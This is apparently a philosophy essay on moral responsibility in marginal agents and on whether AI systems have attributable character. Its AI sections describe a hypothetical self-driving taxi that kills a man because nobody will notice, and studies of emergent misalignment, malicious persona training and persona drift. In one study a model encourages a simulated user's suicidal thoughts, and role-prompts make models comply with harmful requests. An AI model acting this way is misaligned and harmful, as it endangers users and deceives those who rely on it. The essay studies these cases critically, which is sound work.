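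The idea that the psychopath is merely unmoved also fits badly with the 1995 study by James Blair that Shoemaker relied on, which suggests that psychopaths often can't identify what makes an act wrong and just cite "the rules". Finlay considers whether recognising a reason might consist partly in being moved by it, but rejects this as a defence of Shoemaker's view. Psychopaths' moral judgements are mostly close to other people's, yet they plainly give no weight to the rules or to anyone's welfare in their own decisions. Finlay argues that they must therefore be trying to report or imitate the judgements of others, and that they would be better at it if they understood other people's emotions normally. He concludes that they have a deficit in understanding as well as in feeling.

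Shoemaker's main evidence that psychopaths' understanding is intact was one man, Sam Vaknin, the subject of the documentary *I, Psychopath*, who can reportedly analyse other people's feelings with clinical skill. Finlay replies that an intelligent and curious psychopath might have learned this indirectly, and that psychopaths generally do poorly on some emotion-recognition tests. In correspondence, Shoemaker preferred a comparison with someone blind from birth, who knows that grass is green but not what it is like to see green. Finlay thinks not knowing this would be a real failure of understanding, which seems correct, and Shoemaker's later summary of his theory includes both cognitive and emotional empathy. But the evidence is uncertain, and a survey by Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, which Finlay cites, found no conclusive evidence that psychopaths are incompetent at moral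 judgement.

Finlay defends, partly "for the sake of being contrary", the view that psychopaths may be morally but not criminally responsible. Psychopaths show deficits in fear and prudence, so the threat of punishment deters them less, and one psychologist who has worked extensively with them believes that they all commit crimes. Arguably it is unjust to punish people for what they never had the power to avoid. But Finlay thinks that when a psychopath knows the facts that make an act wrong and does it anyway, we may judge him a wrongdoer with a bad character. This conclusion is closer to Shoemaker's than it sounds, because what Finlay calls moral responsibility is mostly what Shoemaker calls attributability.

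Other philosophers exempt psychopaths from moral responsibility altogether. Neil Levy argues that an agent can show others blameworthy disrespect only if he can grasp the norms he is violating. On his view, someone who cannot grasp them fails to respect people but does not show them disrespect. Ruble (2015), in *Responsibility, Blame and the Psychopath*, objects that exemption is less humane than it seems. By his account, Levy and Strawson would have us isolate dangerous psychopaths and detain them indefinitely, and he considers such withdrawal a poor moral response. Ruble, a former mental health professional, also doubts that psychopaths are completely blind to morality or incapable of even small improvements. He proposes holding them responsible in ways that do not involve resentment.

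Talbert takes the opposite view from Levy. He is one of the philosophers, often labelled attributionists, who hold that an agent is open to blame in the full sense if his action reflects his own judgements or attitudes, even if he couldn't have recognised the act as wrong or didn't grow up in decent conditions. So Talbert thinks a psychopath is open to angry blame even though he can't recognise moral reasons. Levy objects that attributionist blame is too close to merely thinking badly of someone. Several attributionists, including Talbert, reply that blame is a form of protest, and that a person can reasonably protest against someone who will never understand why.

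In his review, Talbert objects to Shoemaker's idea that anger seeks acknowledgement. People are angry at committed torturers and slave-owners, at a devoted Mafioso, and at the dead, although they expect no acknowledgement from any of them. Talbert suggests that one kind of anger, or one part of it, is simply a response to another intelligent being's unjustifiable cruelty, whether or not that being could take part in moral conversation.

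Shoemaker can say that the Mafioso has a dormant capacity for empathy, and that the dead wrongdoer had the capacity when he did the wrong. This is a fair answer to Talbert's two examples. They show that anger doesn't need any prospect of success, but neither involves an agent who never had the capacity. The psychopath would settle the matter, but philosophers disagree about him. Still, someone who is angry at a psychopath for torturing her doesn't seem to be making a mistake about him. Perhaps the part of her anger that condemns his cruelty is fitting and the part that demands acknowledgement is not.

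The courts cannot wait for agreement on this. Shaw, in *Legal Responsibility*, suggests that reasonable doubt about whether psychopaths can understand morality should be enough to exempt them from criminal responsibility and punishment. Ruble puts the burden of proof on those who would exempt psychopaths from moral responsibility, and thinks they have not met it. These positions are compatible because undeserved punishment does much more harm than undeserved reproach.

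### Autism, intellectual disability and other conditions

Shoemaker's verdict on autism resembles his verdict on psychopathy, but for different reasons. He considers autistic people whom clinicians have called "high-functioning". Some of them make good decisions once they have all the facts but find it hard to recognise what other people think and feel. He concludes that they are attributable and answerable, but thinks their impaired empathy prevents them from being accountable.

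Shoemaker thinks that adults with mild intellectual disabilities have characters and can empathise, but have difficulty weighing reasons against each other. It may be less than fitting to criticise such a man for poor moral judgement. It can still be fitting to be angry when he hurts someone and to demand that he feel what he has done, because this demand is concrete and he seems fully able to meet it. This is perhaps the theory's most interesting prediction, because many people would assume that anger is less fitting towards someone who is less answerable.

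| Condition | Attributability (disdain, admiration) | Answerability (disapproval, approval) | Accountability (anger, gratitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | Yes | Only in a reduced sense | No, because of impaired empathy |
| Autism (the "high-functioning" group) | Yes | Yes, for certain judgements | No, because of impaired empathy |
| Mild intellectual disability in adults | Yes | No, because of impaired judgement | Yes |
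| Damaging upbringing | Depends on present character | Depends on present judgement | Depends on present capacity for regard |

The last row shows where Shoemaker disagrees with Watson, who thought that a terrible childhood could make it unfair to blame someone fully, as readers of the Harris case often feel. According to Abelson, Shoemaker holds that a person's history does not itself make him responsible or not. It may be useful evidence, since severe abuse can damage the capacity for empathy, but a person whose capacities are intact is still responsible.

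In depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder, it is hard to tell where the deep self ends. When a depressed father stops taking an interest in his children, it is unclear whether the indifference is his own or part of the illness. Compulsive behaviour isn't attributable to someone if it expresses none of her cares or commitments, as when she washes her hands for the tenth time and hates doing it. But people with scrupulosity, an obsessive concern with avoiding moral fault, may regard the obsession as part of who they are, and Shoemaker thinks behaviour arising from it can then be attributable to them. In dementia, some character traits may outlast the ability to judge. This would explain why a woman's kindness can still deserve admiration when it no longer makes sense to ask her to defend her decisions.

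Of these verdicts, the one on autism seems the least convincing. Anger and gratitude form a pair in Shoemaker's theory, and he says that neither is fitting toward the autistic people he has in mind. If so, gratitude would be a mistake toward an autistic friend who drives your mother to the hospital because he knows she is frightened of the bus, which is hard to believe. It also seems wrong to treat difficulty in noticing that someone is hurt as an inability to care about it. An autistic man who has missed a friend's distress may be very sorry when she tells him, and that is the response she wants when she is angry with him.

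Dana Nelkin, in *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency*, points to evidence that at least many autistic people have moral understanding and that others rightly treat them as accountable. She thinks we can distinguish them from psychopaths if we stop treating empathy as a single thing. *Critical Neurodiversity* (2020) also argues that it is far from clear that autistic people lack moral empathy, and that non-autistic people have a limited ability to empathise with them. It gives the example of parents who kill an autistic child and often receive sympathy once others learn of the diagnosis. If failing to empathise with people unlike oneself reduced accountability, it would do so for autistic and non-autistic people alike.

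### Whether there is only one kind

Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, in reply to the 2011 article in which Shoemaker introduced the three kinds. On her view, people are responsible for something if it reflects their own evaluation of reasons, so that it makes sense to ask them to justify it. They are responsible for most of their beliefs and emotions and for many things they forget to do, but not for their height. When we blame people, we are always asking them, at least implicitly, for a justification. What Shoemaker calls accountability is then just answerability in cases where someone has violated an obligation to others, and what he calls attributability is responsibility only if the person can answer for the trait.

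Shoemaker offered examples of attitudes that reflect on a person although she cannot answer for them. The mother of a serial killer may be unable to stop caring about him although she judges him worthless. An ex-wife may go on caring about a man who treated her horribly. Smith doubts that such feelings are independent of reasons. A woman who gave her son up for adoption at birth, and never heard from him, would presumably not feel the same unshakeable concern. So the mother's love seems to respond to a shared history, which she could cite if asked. Smith admits that she cannot prove this of every such case, and she does not think that psychological research has settled the question. Jonathan Haidt's work suggests that people often make up their justifications afterwards, but a quick emotional reaction might still contain a judgement.

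Smith's stronger objection is that Shoemaker's test for attributability is too broad. In the article he counted a feature as attributable if it helps to explain a person's motives and attitudes at a deep level. Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) does that, but few people think those who have it are responsible for it. Smith also points out that someone who calls Joe a coward for not visiting an injured friend will take it back on learning that Joe has severe OCD. She infers that words for character, such as "coward," already imply that a person can answer for what he did.

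Shoemaker answers part of this in his 2015 book, where a psychological feature is attributable to a person only if it expresses their cares and commitments. This excludes most compulsions. If Joe longs to visit his friend but cannot leave the house, his absence doesn't show what he cares about. That alone is a reason to stop calling him a coward, and we don't need to ask whether he can justify himself. Smith's example therefore supports a limit on attributability but doesn't show that the limit is answerability.

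Smith also challenges the distinction between answerability and accountability. Shoemaker described a husband, George, who gives his wife Martha carnations every year despite her repeated hints that she would like something else. She is disappointed and stops hinting. In a second story, George has several affairs, and Martha swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker took her reactions to show two ways of holding George responsible. Smith replies that George's failure in the second story is just much worse. She adds a third version in which Martha finally loses her temper about the carnations. Nothing about George has changed, so it would be strange if he had become responsible in a different sense. In her view, disappointment, resentment and reproach lie on a single continuum, and where our response should fall depends on factors such as the seriousness of the offence and our relationship to the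 offender.

This seems right about George. But he is an ordinary adult with every capacity in question, so we shouldn't expect his case to separate the kinds of responsibility. Marginal agents are better evidence. If responsibility varied only in amount, we could rank people from less to more responsible, and anyone lower in the ranking would be less open to every kind of response. On Shoemaker's verdicts we cannot rank people this way, because some have more capacity for judging reasons than for regarding others, and the reverse is true of adults with mild intellectual disabilities.

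The argument depends on the verdicts, though. If the verdict on autism is wrong, half of the contrast rests on psychopaths, who are barely answerable for their moral conduct either. The other half is more persuasive. It rests on the adult with an intellectual disability who can be sorry for what he did but finds it hard to weigh reasons. Smith could say that feeling sorry shows that he does judge, in a simple way, that he should not have done it. The dispute would then be about how much reasoning a judgement takes. In practice, we should respond to him in much the same way on either account.

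### Whether capacity tests shut people out

Philosophers of disability and neurodiversity make a more basic objection, to the assumption that people must pass a test of mental capacity before others treat them as responsible. Stephanie Jenkins, whose work Biopolitical Philosophy describes, calls this assumption the "capacities criterion" and argues that it casts disabled people as dependents who contribute nothing to moral life. On this view, other people exempt those with unusual minds through attitudes, laws and institutions, and philosophers then describe the exemption as if it were a natural fact about the people exempted. August Gorman adds that the pity that comes with exemption is often unwelcome. Virgil Murthy, a philosopher who describes himself as an addict, objects to theorists who use addicts as puzzle cases while ignoring the injustices addicts face.

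This objection applies to Shoemaker's method, because if our mixed feelings about autistic or mentally ill people come partly from fear or ignorance, they are poor evidence about anyone's capacities.

Shoemaker himself describes two harms of exclusion in *Disordered, Disabled, Disregarded, Dismissed* (2022). People whom others exempt lose warmth and emotional engagement, a loss he calls "emotional starvation". They also lose recognition, because demanding regard from someone means accepting that she may demand it in return. He cites the philosopher Jonathan Glover's interviews at Broadmoor, a psychiatric hospital in England, with violent patients who had antisocial personality disorder. Many had childhoods marked by abuse, humiliation and lack of recognition. If a lack of recognition can help produce the disorder, withholding recognition from people because they have the disorder may make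 things worse.

One response, which Shoemaker connects with Glover, is to treat the person until she becomes accountable. Critics reply that this locates the whole problem in her and ignores social barriers. A second response is to remove those barriers, as adding a ramp does for a building. Shoemaker thinks neither is enough by itself. Strawson joined being accountable with being someone others can have a personal relationship with, and Shoemaker proposes to separate the two. He also notes that very few people are exempt in every part of life. Someone with depression might be exempt only from certain expectations about energy and enthusiasm.

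Separating the three kinds of responsibility gives the best reply to the objection. Eva Feder Kittay argues that people are persons because they depend on one another and form emotional ties, whatever their cognitive abilities. That is a good reason to reject any capacity test for love, respect or rights, but it leaves open whether it is fair to be angry with someone for failing to notice something he was unable to notice. If we dropped every capacity test for anger, the people least able to meet its demands would suffer most from it. We can protect them, in line with Watson's point about fairness, by testing for the specific capacity an attitude presupposes and exempting those who lack it from that attitude only.

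The reply doesn't address the complaint about who does the testing. People with the same diagnosis have very different abilities, and the outsiders who apply the diagnosis are often wrong about what those people can do. The verdict on autism looks like one such mistake. Disabled philosophers ask theorists to start from what neurodivergent people say about their own agency, and this seems right. An autistic woman who says she wants others to be angry with her when she lets them down, and to tell her why, gives better evidence of her accountability than a stranger's intuition about people with her diagnosis.

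These arguments should make us careful about using marginal agents as models for machines. The theory is useful because it lets us ask separately about an AI system's character, judgement and regard for others. Its verdicts about people are harder to apply to machines. A psychopath lacks some human capacities but has many others, and the verdict that disdain is fitting toward him depends on the ones he has. He cares about things, perhaps money or getting his own way, which is why his cruelty expresses a character. An AI system that discusses morality fluently, and perhaps feels nothing, may resemble him in lacking empathy, but that gives no reason to think it cares about anything.

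## Attributability without accountability: whether conduct can express an AI system's character

Attributability requires less of an agent than answerability or accountability does. A man can be cruel even if he grasps no moral demands and feels nothing for the people he hurts. If AI systems have any kind of responsibility, attributability seems the most likely kind.

Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, thinks existing AI systems have no character for their conduct to express. When a self-driving car injures someone, bystanders may be angry at a driver who turns out not to exist, and then have nowhere to direct their anger. Tollon asks whether the car itself could be a fitting target, and concludes that existing AI systems are exempt from all three of Shoemaker's kinds of responsibility. They have no character to disdain, because they care about nothing, and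 any values they seem to stand for come from the people who designed and deployed them. They are not answerable, because they can supply technical explanations but make no judgements. They are not accountable, because they cannot weigh other people's interests or take up anyone's point of view, and so show neither regard nor disregard. Tollon compares anger at an AI system with his anger at a phone that fails while he is ordering running shoes. The phone did frustrate him, but the anger that belongs to accountability moves people to retaliate, which would be absurd against a phone.

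He gives the least argument for his view of character. He says disdain for an AI system makes no more sense than complaining that a car is refusing to start on purpose. But a car isn't pursuing anything, so we can't use the comparison to decide what to think of a machine that chooses means to a goal and takes into account whether anyone is watching.

### Two taxi drivers

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, imagine such a machine, but they begin with a human. Travis is a taxi driver who wants only to make as much money as he can. He usually obeys traffic rules because that pays, but breaks them when it is faster and nobody is looking. One night, he sees a man lying in a narrow lane. His passengers are deep in conversation. He cannot drive around the man, and stopping or turning back would take time, so he runs him over.

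Tesber is a self-driving taxi in the same lane whose main goal is to maximise profit. It has learned when obeying the rules serves that goal and when it doesn't, and it monitors its passengers and the street. It detects the man, infers that running him over is the most efficient course and that nobody will find out, and does it.

Travis is ruthless and selfish, and we would think badly of him for it. Altehenger and colleagues ask what could make it wrong to think the same of Tesber, which seems just as indifferent to the man's life. They mean a limited response they call attributability blame. It combines a negative judgement of the agent, for example that he is cruel, with disapproval of what he did, but doesn't include anger, resentment or indignation. We often blame people this way, as when someone attributes a coming strike to the lorry drivers' greed, perhaps without getting angry. This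 kind of blame doesn't imply that its target deserves to suffer or owes anyone an explanation.

The name could mislead, since Shoemaker counts disapproval under answerability. Attributability blame is closer to Watson's example of calling someone's conduct shoddy. Altehenger and colleagues also want this blame to be fitting, and they claim that Tesber really has the fault, whereas blaming a machine might be useful even if it were blameless.

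To show this, they use Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's theory of blame, on which to care about something is to desire it intrinsically, that is, for its own sake. An agent is blameworthy for an act if an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad, or the lack of an intrinsic desire for something right or good, explains the act. The desire or its absence has to explain the act by making it rational, which means roughly that the act best satisfies the desires the agent does have. A military drone that wanted only to kill people would show ill will, while a healthcare robot that wanted to relieve suffering would show good will. Tesber's fault is that it lacks a desire it ought to have.

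### What it takes to want something

Before we can say that Tesber lacks good desires, we need to know whether it can have desires at all. Altehenger and colleagues go through four theories of what a desire is.

On the standard functionalist theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Tesber does whatever it represents as most profitable, and no deeper aim explains why, so it seems to desire profit intrinsically. A functionalist might object that Tesber has no beliefs because beliefs must play a part in what an agent says. Altehenger and colleagues reply that this requirement would also imply that infants, most animals and some people with severe aphasia have no beliefs.

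According to a related theory, teleofunctionalism, a desire is a state whose function is to cause certain behaviour. In animals, evolution and learning give states their functions. Altehenger and colleagues argue that design can do so too, since otherwise even an android with a human's dispositions and way of processing information would have no desires.

Arpaly and Schroeder hold a reward theory, on which an agent desires whatever its learning system treats as a reward. Suppose Louis is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. If seeing people smile at him makes his brain more likely to release a signal that strengthens the connection behind the successful step, then Louis intrinsically desires that people smile at him. Many AI systems also learn from rewards. On this theory, Tesber wants higher profits if its learning mechanism treats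 them as a reward.

The phenomenological theory makes it hardest to attribute desires to machines, because it identifies desires with dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure. Altehenger and colleagues say that nobody knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, so we cannot rule out that a machine has feelings. That is true, but it gives their conclusion very little support, because the mere possibility that Tesber wants something doesn't justify calling it ruthless.

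They also think it fairly obvious that many AI systems have desires on weaker views such as Daniel Dennett's. For Dennett, roughly, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as having them. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, disputes even this, arguing that existing language models and reinforcement learning systems have no mental states, either on interpretive views like Dennett's or on views that require mental representations. But Semler also holds that moral agency does not require consciousness and that AI systems could in principle be moral agents, so the disagreement is only about present systems.

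### Blaming an agent for a missing desire

Tesber wants only profit when it drives. It therefore lacks a desire for what is right as a whole, which would be a desire to maximise happiness if utilitarianism were true. It also lacks a desire for the relevant part of what is right, which is to avoid killing people. Tesber is blameworthy only if this lack explains what it did.

Arpaly and Schroeder suggest that an absent cause explains an event only if its presence would have made a difference in a nearby possible world, that is, in a way things might fairly easily have gone. When crops fail because the rains did not come, this condition is met, since it might easily have rained. The crops would also have survived if aliens had made every creature on Earth immortal, but nobody would explain the failure by the fact that they didn't.

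Tesber seems to pass this test. Its programmers could have given it a desire to avoid killing people, or it could have learned one, and with that desire it would have stopped. Altehenger and colleagues think small children and animals fail the test because their biology keeps them from having such a sophisticated desire in any nearby world. The theory therefore doesn't imply that a toddler is blameworthy, an implication that would have counted against it.

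This depends on which desire we ask about. A toddler who bites her brother needs only to want him not to be hurt, as toddlers often do. She doesn't need a sophisticated desire to avoid killing people. Arpaly and Schroeder count relieving suffering among the things it is good to desire for their own sake. There is surely a nearby world, perhaps later the same afternoon, in which the girl wants her brother not to be hurt enough that she doesn't bite him. A dog might have been gentle with children if someone else had trained it. Altehenger and colleagues could insist on a desire that involves understanding what death is, but then it is no longer clear that a programmer could easily have given Tesber one.

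The test also has trouble with psychopaths. Responding to the worry that Travis may be one, Altehenger and colleagues note that many theorists count psychopaths blameworthy in the attributability sense. But suppose a psychopath's indifference has such deep biological roots that he doesn't care about other people in any nearby world. By the reasoning that spares the toddler, the missing concern doesn't explain his cruelty. Counting worlds where his brain developed differently as "nearby" would make him blameworthy, but also the toddler, whose brain will soon develop differently. The test also makes the result for machines depend on how flexible their design is, which is odd. If two taxis ran a man over in the same way, only the one that engineers could easily have modified would count as ruthless, because the other had no room for a second goal.

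Altehenger and colleagues have a better reply. They say that even if toddlers were blameworthy in this sense, that would not be so bad, because attributability blame does not license punishment. People call a three-year-old spiteful without thinking she deserves anything for it. But if we accept this reply, the nearby-worlds test no longer separates machines from children. It only sorts good explanations from bad ones, as Arpaly and Schroeder intended. Whether Tesber has a character at all then depends on whether wanting, in Tesber's sense, amounts to caring.

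### If caring takes emotion

Shoemaker identifies caring about something with being disposed to feel certain emotions about it. Chandra Sripada, who also thinks that blameworthy conduct expresses what an agent cares about, describes caring as a complex motivational state closely tied to the agent's judgements of value. Altehenger and colleagues set both views aside because they don't want to claim that AI systems have emotions or make such judgements. They add that if AI systems did, these views would also allow them to be blameworthy. That is fair, but it leaves their argument conditional. If Shoemaker is right about caring and Tesber feels nothing, Tesber's conduct expresses no cares and Tollon is right about Tesber.

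Shoemaker's view of caring has much in its favour. A woman who cares about her garden worries in a drought and is relieved when it rains. If she pursued the garden's health efficiently but stayed unmoved when all of it died, we would doubt that she cared. Tesber is similarly unmoved, since it would not miss the money if an engineer replaced "maximise profit" with "minimise distance". Carissa Véliz goes further than Shoemaker needs to by arguing that algorithms lack desires, agency and quality of will because they are not sentient. Altehenger and colleagues reject her view but do not argue against it at length.

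Some words for character presuppose more than others, and this limits which of them could be true of Tesber. "Selfish" seems false. Travis puts his own good before another man's life, but Tesber has no good of its own for the profits to serve, and they go to its owner. "Ruthless" is more plausible if it means only that the agent lets nothing stand in the way of its aim. Shoemaker's disdain presupposes more than either word, since to disdain someone is to see him as low because of what he cares about. So we might be entitled to call Tesber ruthless and disapprove of how it drives, even though disdain for it would be a mistake. Someone who rejects emotion-based theories of caring could allow disdain as well.

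### Whether language models have stable traits

Tesber is an imaginary machine whose inventors told us its one goal. Large language models come with no such description, and the theories of desire apply to them less neatly.

On Arpaly and Schroeder's reward theory, a typical chatbot may have no intrinsic desires during a conversation. The rewards that shaped it came from a training process outside the model, which does not usually run while people use it, so the model may then have no learning system that treats anything as a reward. A functionalist requires only a standing disposition, and researchers can test whether a model has one.

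In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained eleven personas, including loving, sarcastic, sycophantic and deliberately malicious ones, into each of three small openly available models. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each persona, and a larger model acted out the persona to supply training examples. The model being trained then wrote accounts of its own character and held conversations with itself, and Maiya and colleagues trained it further on 12,000 of these texts.

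Since models' self-reports are weak evidence, they tested which traits the models chose. They told a model to adopt one of two traits for a conversation without saying which it had chosen, and had another model judge which it had adopted. They repeated this with random pairs from a list of about 150 traits until they had 25,000 judgements. Before training, the three models ranked the traits rather differently, with an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving persona, the correlation was 0.87. Training also suppressed opposite traits, such as arrogance, that the persona's statements were not written to discourage.

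The new traits were fairly hard to remove. Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves, and trained a classifier to recognise the persona from the replies. Models given a persona only through written instructions often reverted to an ordinary helpful assistant, while those trained to have one kept it better on average. In another test, the original model gave the first answer and the trained model had to continue. The classifier then scored between 0.86 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect, against 0.66 to 0.84 for models trained without the stage of writing about themselves.

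Much of this concerns manner. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, poetic and casual versions all declined to help, each in its own tone, and a person's tone in declining tells us little about what he cares about. The malicious persona is more interesting, because its statements favoured advice that sounds helpful but does harm. One model trained on this persona fell from 59.2 to 41.9 per cent on ARC Challenge, a standard test of reasoning rather than character. Maiya and colleagues suggest that the persona may have caused the drop. But the model's training examples included many subtly wrong answers, so the scores alone don't show whether it was answering wrongly on purpose or had become worse at reasoning.

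Researchers have also produced bad traits by accident. Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated tasks, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduces the effect by training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on data about risky finance. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent, and the model's score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. This is roughly the pattern we expect of a vice, since we would not be surprised if a man who cheats his clients also lied to his friends.

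However, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven across test questions. They could partly predict the model's scores on particular questions from its internal activity before the narrow training. So that training may partly bring out tendencies the model already had.

Researchers can also use that internal activity to measure and change traits directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the technique of persona vectors. Researchers average a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, separately for when it shows a trait and when it does not. The difference between the two averages is a direction they can monitor, strengthen or suppress. In the Llama experiment, researchers did something similar with a direction for honesty taken from the model before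 its bad training. Pushing the misaligned model along it raised the honesty score to between 74.6 and 79.4 per cent, depending on the method, higher than before the bad training. Yet between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent of its answers were still misaligned. Honesty and general good conduct evidently don't rise and fall together in this model, just as they don't always in people.

A chatbot's ordinary helpful character can shift with the topic of conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three open models while they played 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the models' default assistant. Lu and colleagues then had other AI systems play users in 100 conversations on each of four kinds of topic, lasting up to fifteen turns. The models stayed close to the default when discussing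 coding or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions of AI. In one case, a model encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

Lu and colleagues' most awkward finding for anyone looking for a settled character is that the user's latest message accounted for between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in how close the model's next reply was to its default persona. A model that had moved away from that persona was also somewhat more likely to answer harmful requests. When the researchers told the models to play characters likely to comply with such requests, the models gave harmful answers between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent without the role. They conclude that training ties models only loosely to their default persona. By keeping the activations within their normal range, they cut the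 harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent in two models with no loss on tests of ability. These are open models, much less capable than the best systems now in use, and larger commercial ones may be steadier.

Other experiments find a gap between how models describe themselves and how they act. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play people with different degrees of ADHD, or gave them no role. The models' reports of their own traits stayed highly stable across 3,473 conversations and within another 1,370 that ran to eighteen turns, but observers' ratings showed the persona fading as conversations went on. *PTCBENCH* (2026) reports that models have a reproducible personality under neutral conditions, and that telling them they are in a particular place shifts it. The shifts were modest for the underlying models, but AutoGen, a system for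 building AI agents, scored nearly 20 points lower on the benchmark's conscientiousness scale in several locations.

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes this sort of gap with a distinction from economics between stated preferences, which are what a person says she prefers, and revealed preferences, which are what she chooses when she has to give something up. Attributability concerns what conduct expresses, and a model can easily recite good values. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares the two kinds of preference by having models choose between actions in everyday dilemmas, then choose again once the text spells out the values behind each action. Models that had gone through alignment training, with one exception, changed their choices less often, and larger models were usually more consistent.

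So training does give these systems dispositions of their own, which survive some pressure and spread beyond the cases they trained on. But human character also has to show itself when that means giving something up, and most of these tests don't require the model to give up anything. Before calling an agent dishonest for giving a user a false account of her deleted files, we would want to know what it does when honesty means failing at the task, and when it has no sign that anyone will check. Travis shows what he is like because he thinks nobody is looking. Character allows some variation, since people also behave differently at work and at home, but it is harder to attribute honesty or malice to an agent if the latest message can usually switch it from one to the other.

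### Whose character it would be

Suppose a chatbot lies consistently across many situations. The dishonesty might belong to the model, to the persona the model produces, or to the company that trained it.

According to Lu and colleagues, a language model first learns to play many characters by predicting what each would say, and its developers then train it to play one of them, the assistant. We might therefore compare the model to an actor, whom we don't disdain for Iago's malice, though an actor has a character of his own offstage and it is difficult to find anything comparable behind the chatbot. Before the assistant training, a model will continue a saint's diary or a swindler's letter with equal readiness. When Lu and colleagues steered two such models toward the assistant, the models wrote more often as helpful people such as therapists and consultants. The assistant therefore seems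 to come mostly from characters in the training text and hardly at all from a hidden performer.

The persona is a better candidate because users interact with it, and words such as "sycophantic" or "reckless" describe it more naturally than they describe a set of weights. Unlike Iago, it also acts in the real world, where it can delete someone's files. But it is hard to say when we are dealing with the same persona again. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) points out that people who discuss such agents tend to assume they persist over time, act consistently and have clear boundaries. The underlying models keep no memory between requests, give varying outputs, and react to small changes of wording. Thousands of copies of a persona may also be running at once. If one copy lies, we can fairly judge the others by it only if they share the disposition. A trait that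 most copies show in most conversations could count as part of the persona's character, but a lie that one copy tells after an hour of odd prompting probably shouldn't.

Tollon would attribute the character to the developers, because any values the system has come from them. Emergent misalignment is a problem for this view. Training a model on insecure code may make it generally malicious when the developer never wanted that. We may think him careless, but we can't attribute the malice to him. Where a trait comes from and whose trait it is are separate questions, as Altehenger and colleagues insist when they reply that Travis would be ruthless even if manipulators had made him so. Developers can also show their own character in what they build. If a company knowingly trains a chatbot to flatter lonely people into paying for it, the greed belongs to the company, not the chatbot.

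Theories of desire disagree about such accidental traits. For a functionalist, unwanted malice is as much a disposition as wanted helpfulness. A teleofunctionalist identifies a desire by its function, and neither the designers nor the narrow training gave the general malice a function. The malice would then be a malfunction rather than a vice, and only the traits that training aimed at could be the system's desires. On this view, we could praise a model for the kindness its makers intended but never blame it for cruelty they did not intend, which seems too convenient for the makers.

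### Sampling and choosing

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, published at a leading machine learning conference, the engineer Joseph Keshet (2026) argues that language models cannot be morally responsible for anything. On Keshet's view, responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality, meaning states that are about something for the agent itself, and must be able to regard its actions as its own. Keshet equates this kind of agency with the free will that matters for responsibility, and argues that language models lack both features.

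His example of intrinsic intentionality is someone who looks into a yard and thinks there is a dog there. If there is no dog, she has made a mistake. A thermometer that shows 22°C when it is 15°C has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake, and its reading is about the temperature only because people use it that way. He thinks the outputs of language models are about things only in this derived way.

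The title refers to how models produce text. At each step a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet argues that this variation is not choice, because randomness makes an output unpredictable without making anyone its author. He makes no exception for models that write out several lines of reasoning and pick the most common result, since the same mechanism produces each line.

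He is right about randomness, but less follows from it than the title suggests. An operator can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, without making the model any more or less of an agent. If a model has a character, it is found in the probabilities. An honest model would be far more likely to tell the truth than to lie across a wide range of situations, and its honesty would depend little on which token is drawn.

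Keshet also says that models learn only to predict the next token of human text, and that sampling plays no part in training. This describes the first stage, but developers commonly then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens those that score well. Maiya and colleagues also trained their models on conversations that the models had held with themselves. So statistical regularity in human language does not fully explain what shaped such models, though none of this shows that a model's states mean anything to it.

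The argument therefore depends mainly on intrinsic intentionality, for which Keshet draws on older work by John Searle and Stevan Harnad. Searle argued that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, and Harnad asked how symbols defined only by other symbols could mean anything. Functionalists say that mental states are whatever plays the right causal role. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs would not show that the system's states are meaningful for it. But functionalists also care about the causes inside a system, so he would have to show that its internal organisation is of the wrong kind. Altehenger and colleagues find Searle's kind of argument unconvincing, though they mostly refer readers to other critics.

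Keshet accepts that free will may be compatible with determinism, but says that models respond to correlations, whereas free agents respond to reasons. A critic could answer that both descriptions might be true of one system, just as a person can respond to reasons while her brain cells respond to chemical signals.

Keshet also makes an argument that doesn't depend on Searle. A model may tell one user that people ought to keep their promises and later give another a justification for breaking one, with no way to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise lists models' ability to answer from several incompatible moral perspectives among the obstacles to assessing their moral competence. A barrister also argues both sides in different cases, but she has her own opinion outside court. This inconsistency in models is the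 strongest part of Keshet's case, and it is a matter of degree. If larger and better trained models choose more consistently, as the dilemma study suggests they often do, this part of his case weakens as models improve.

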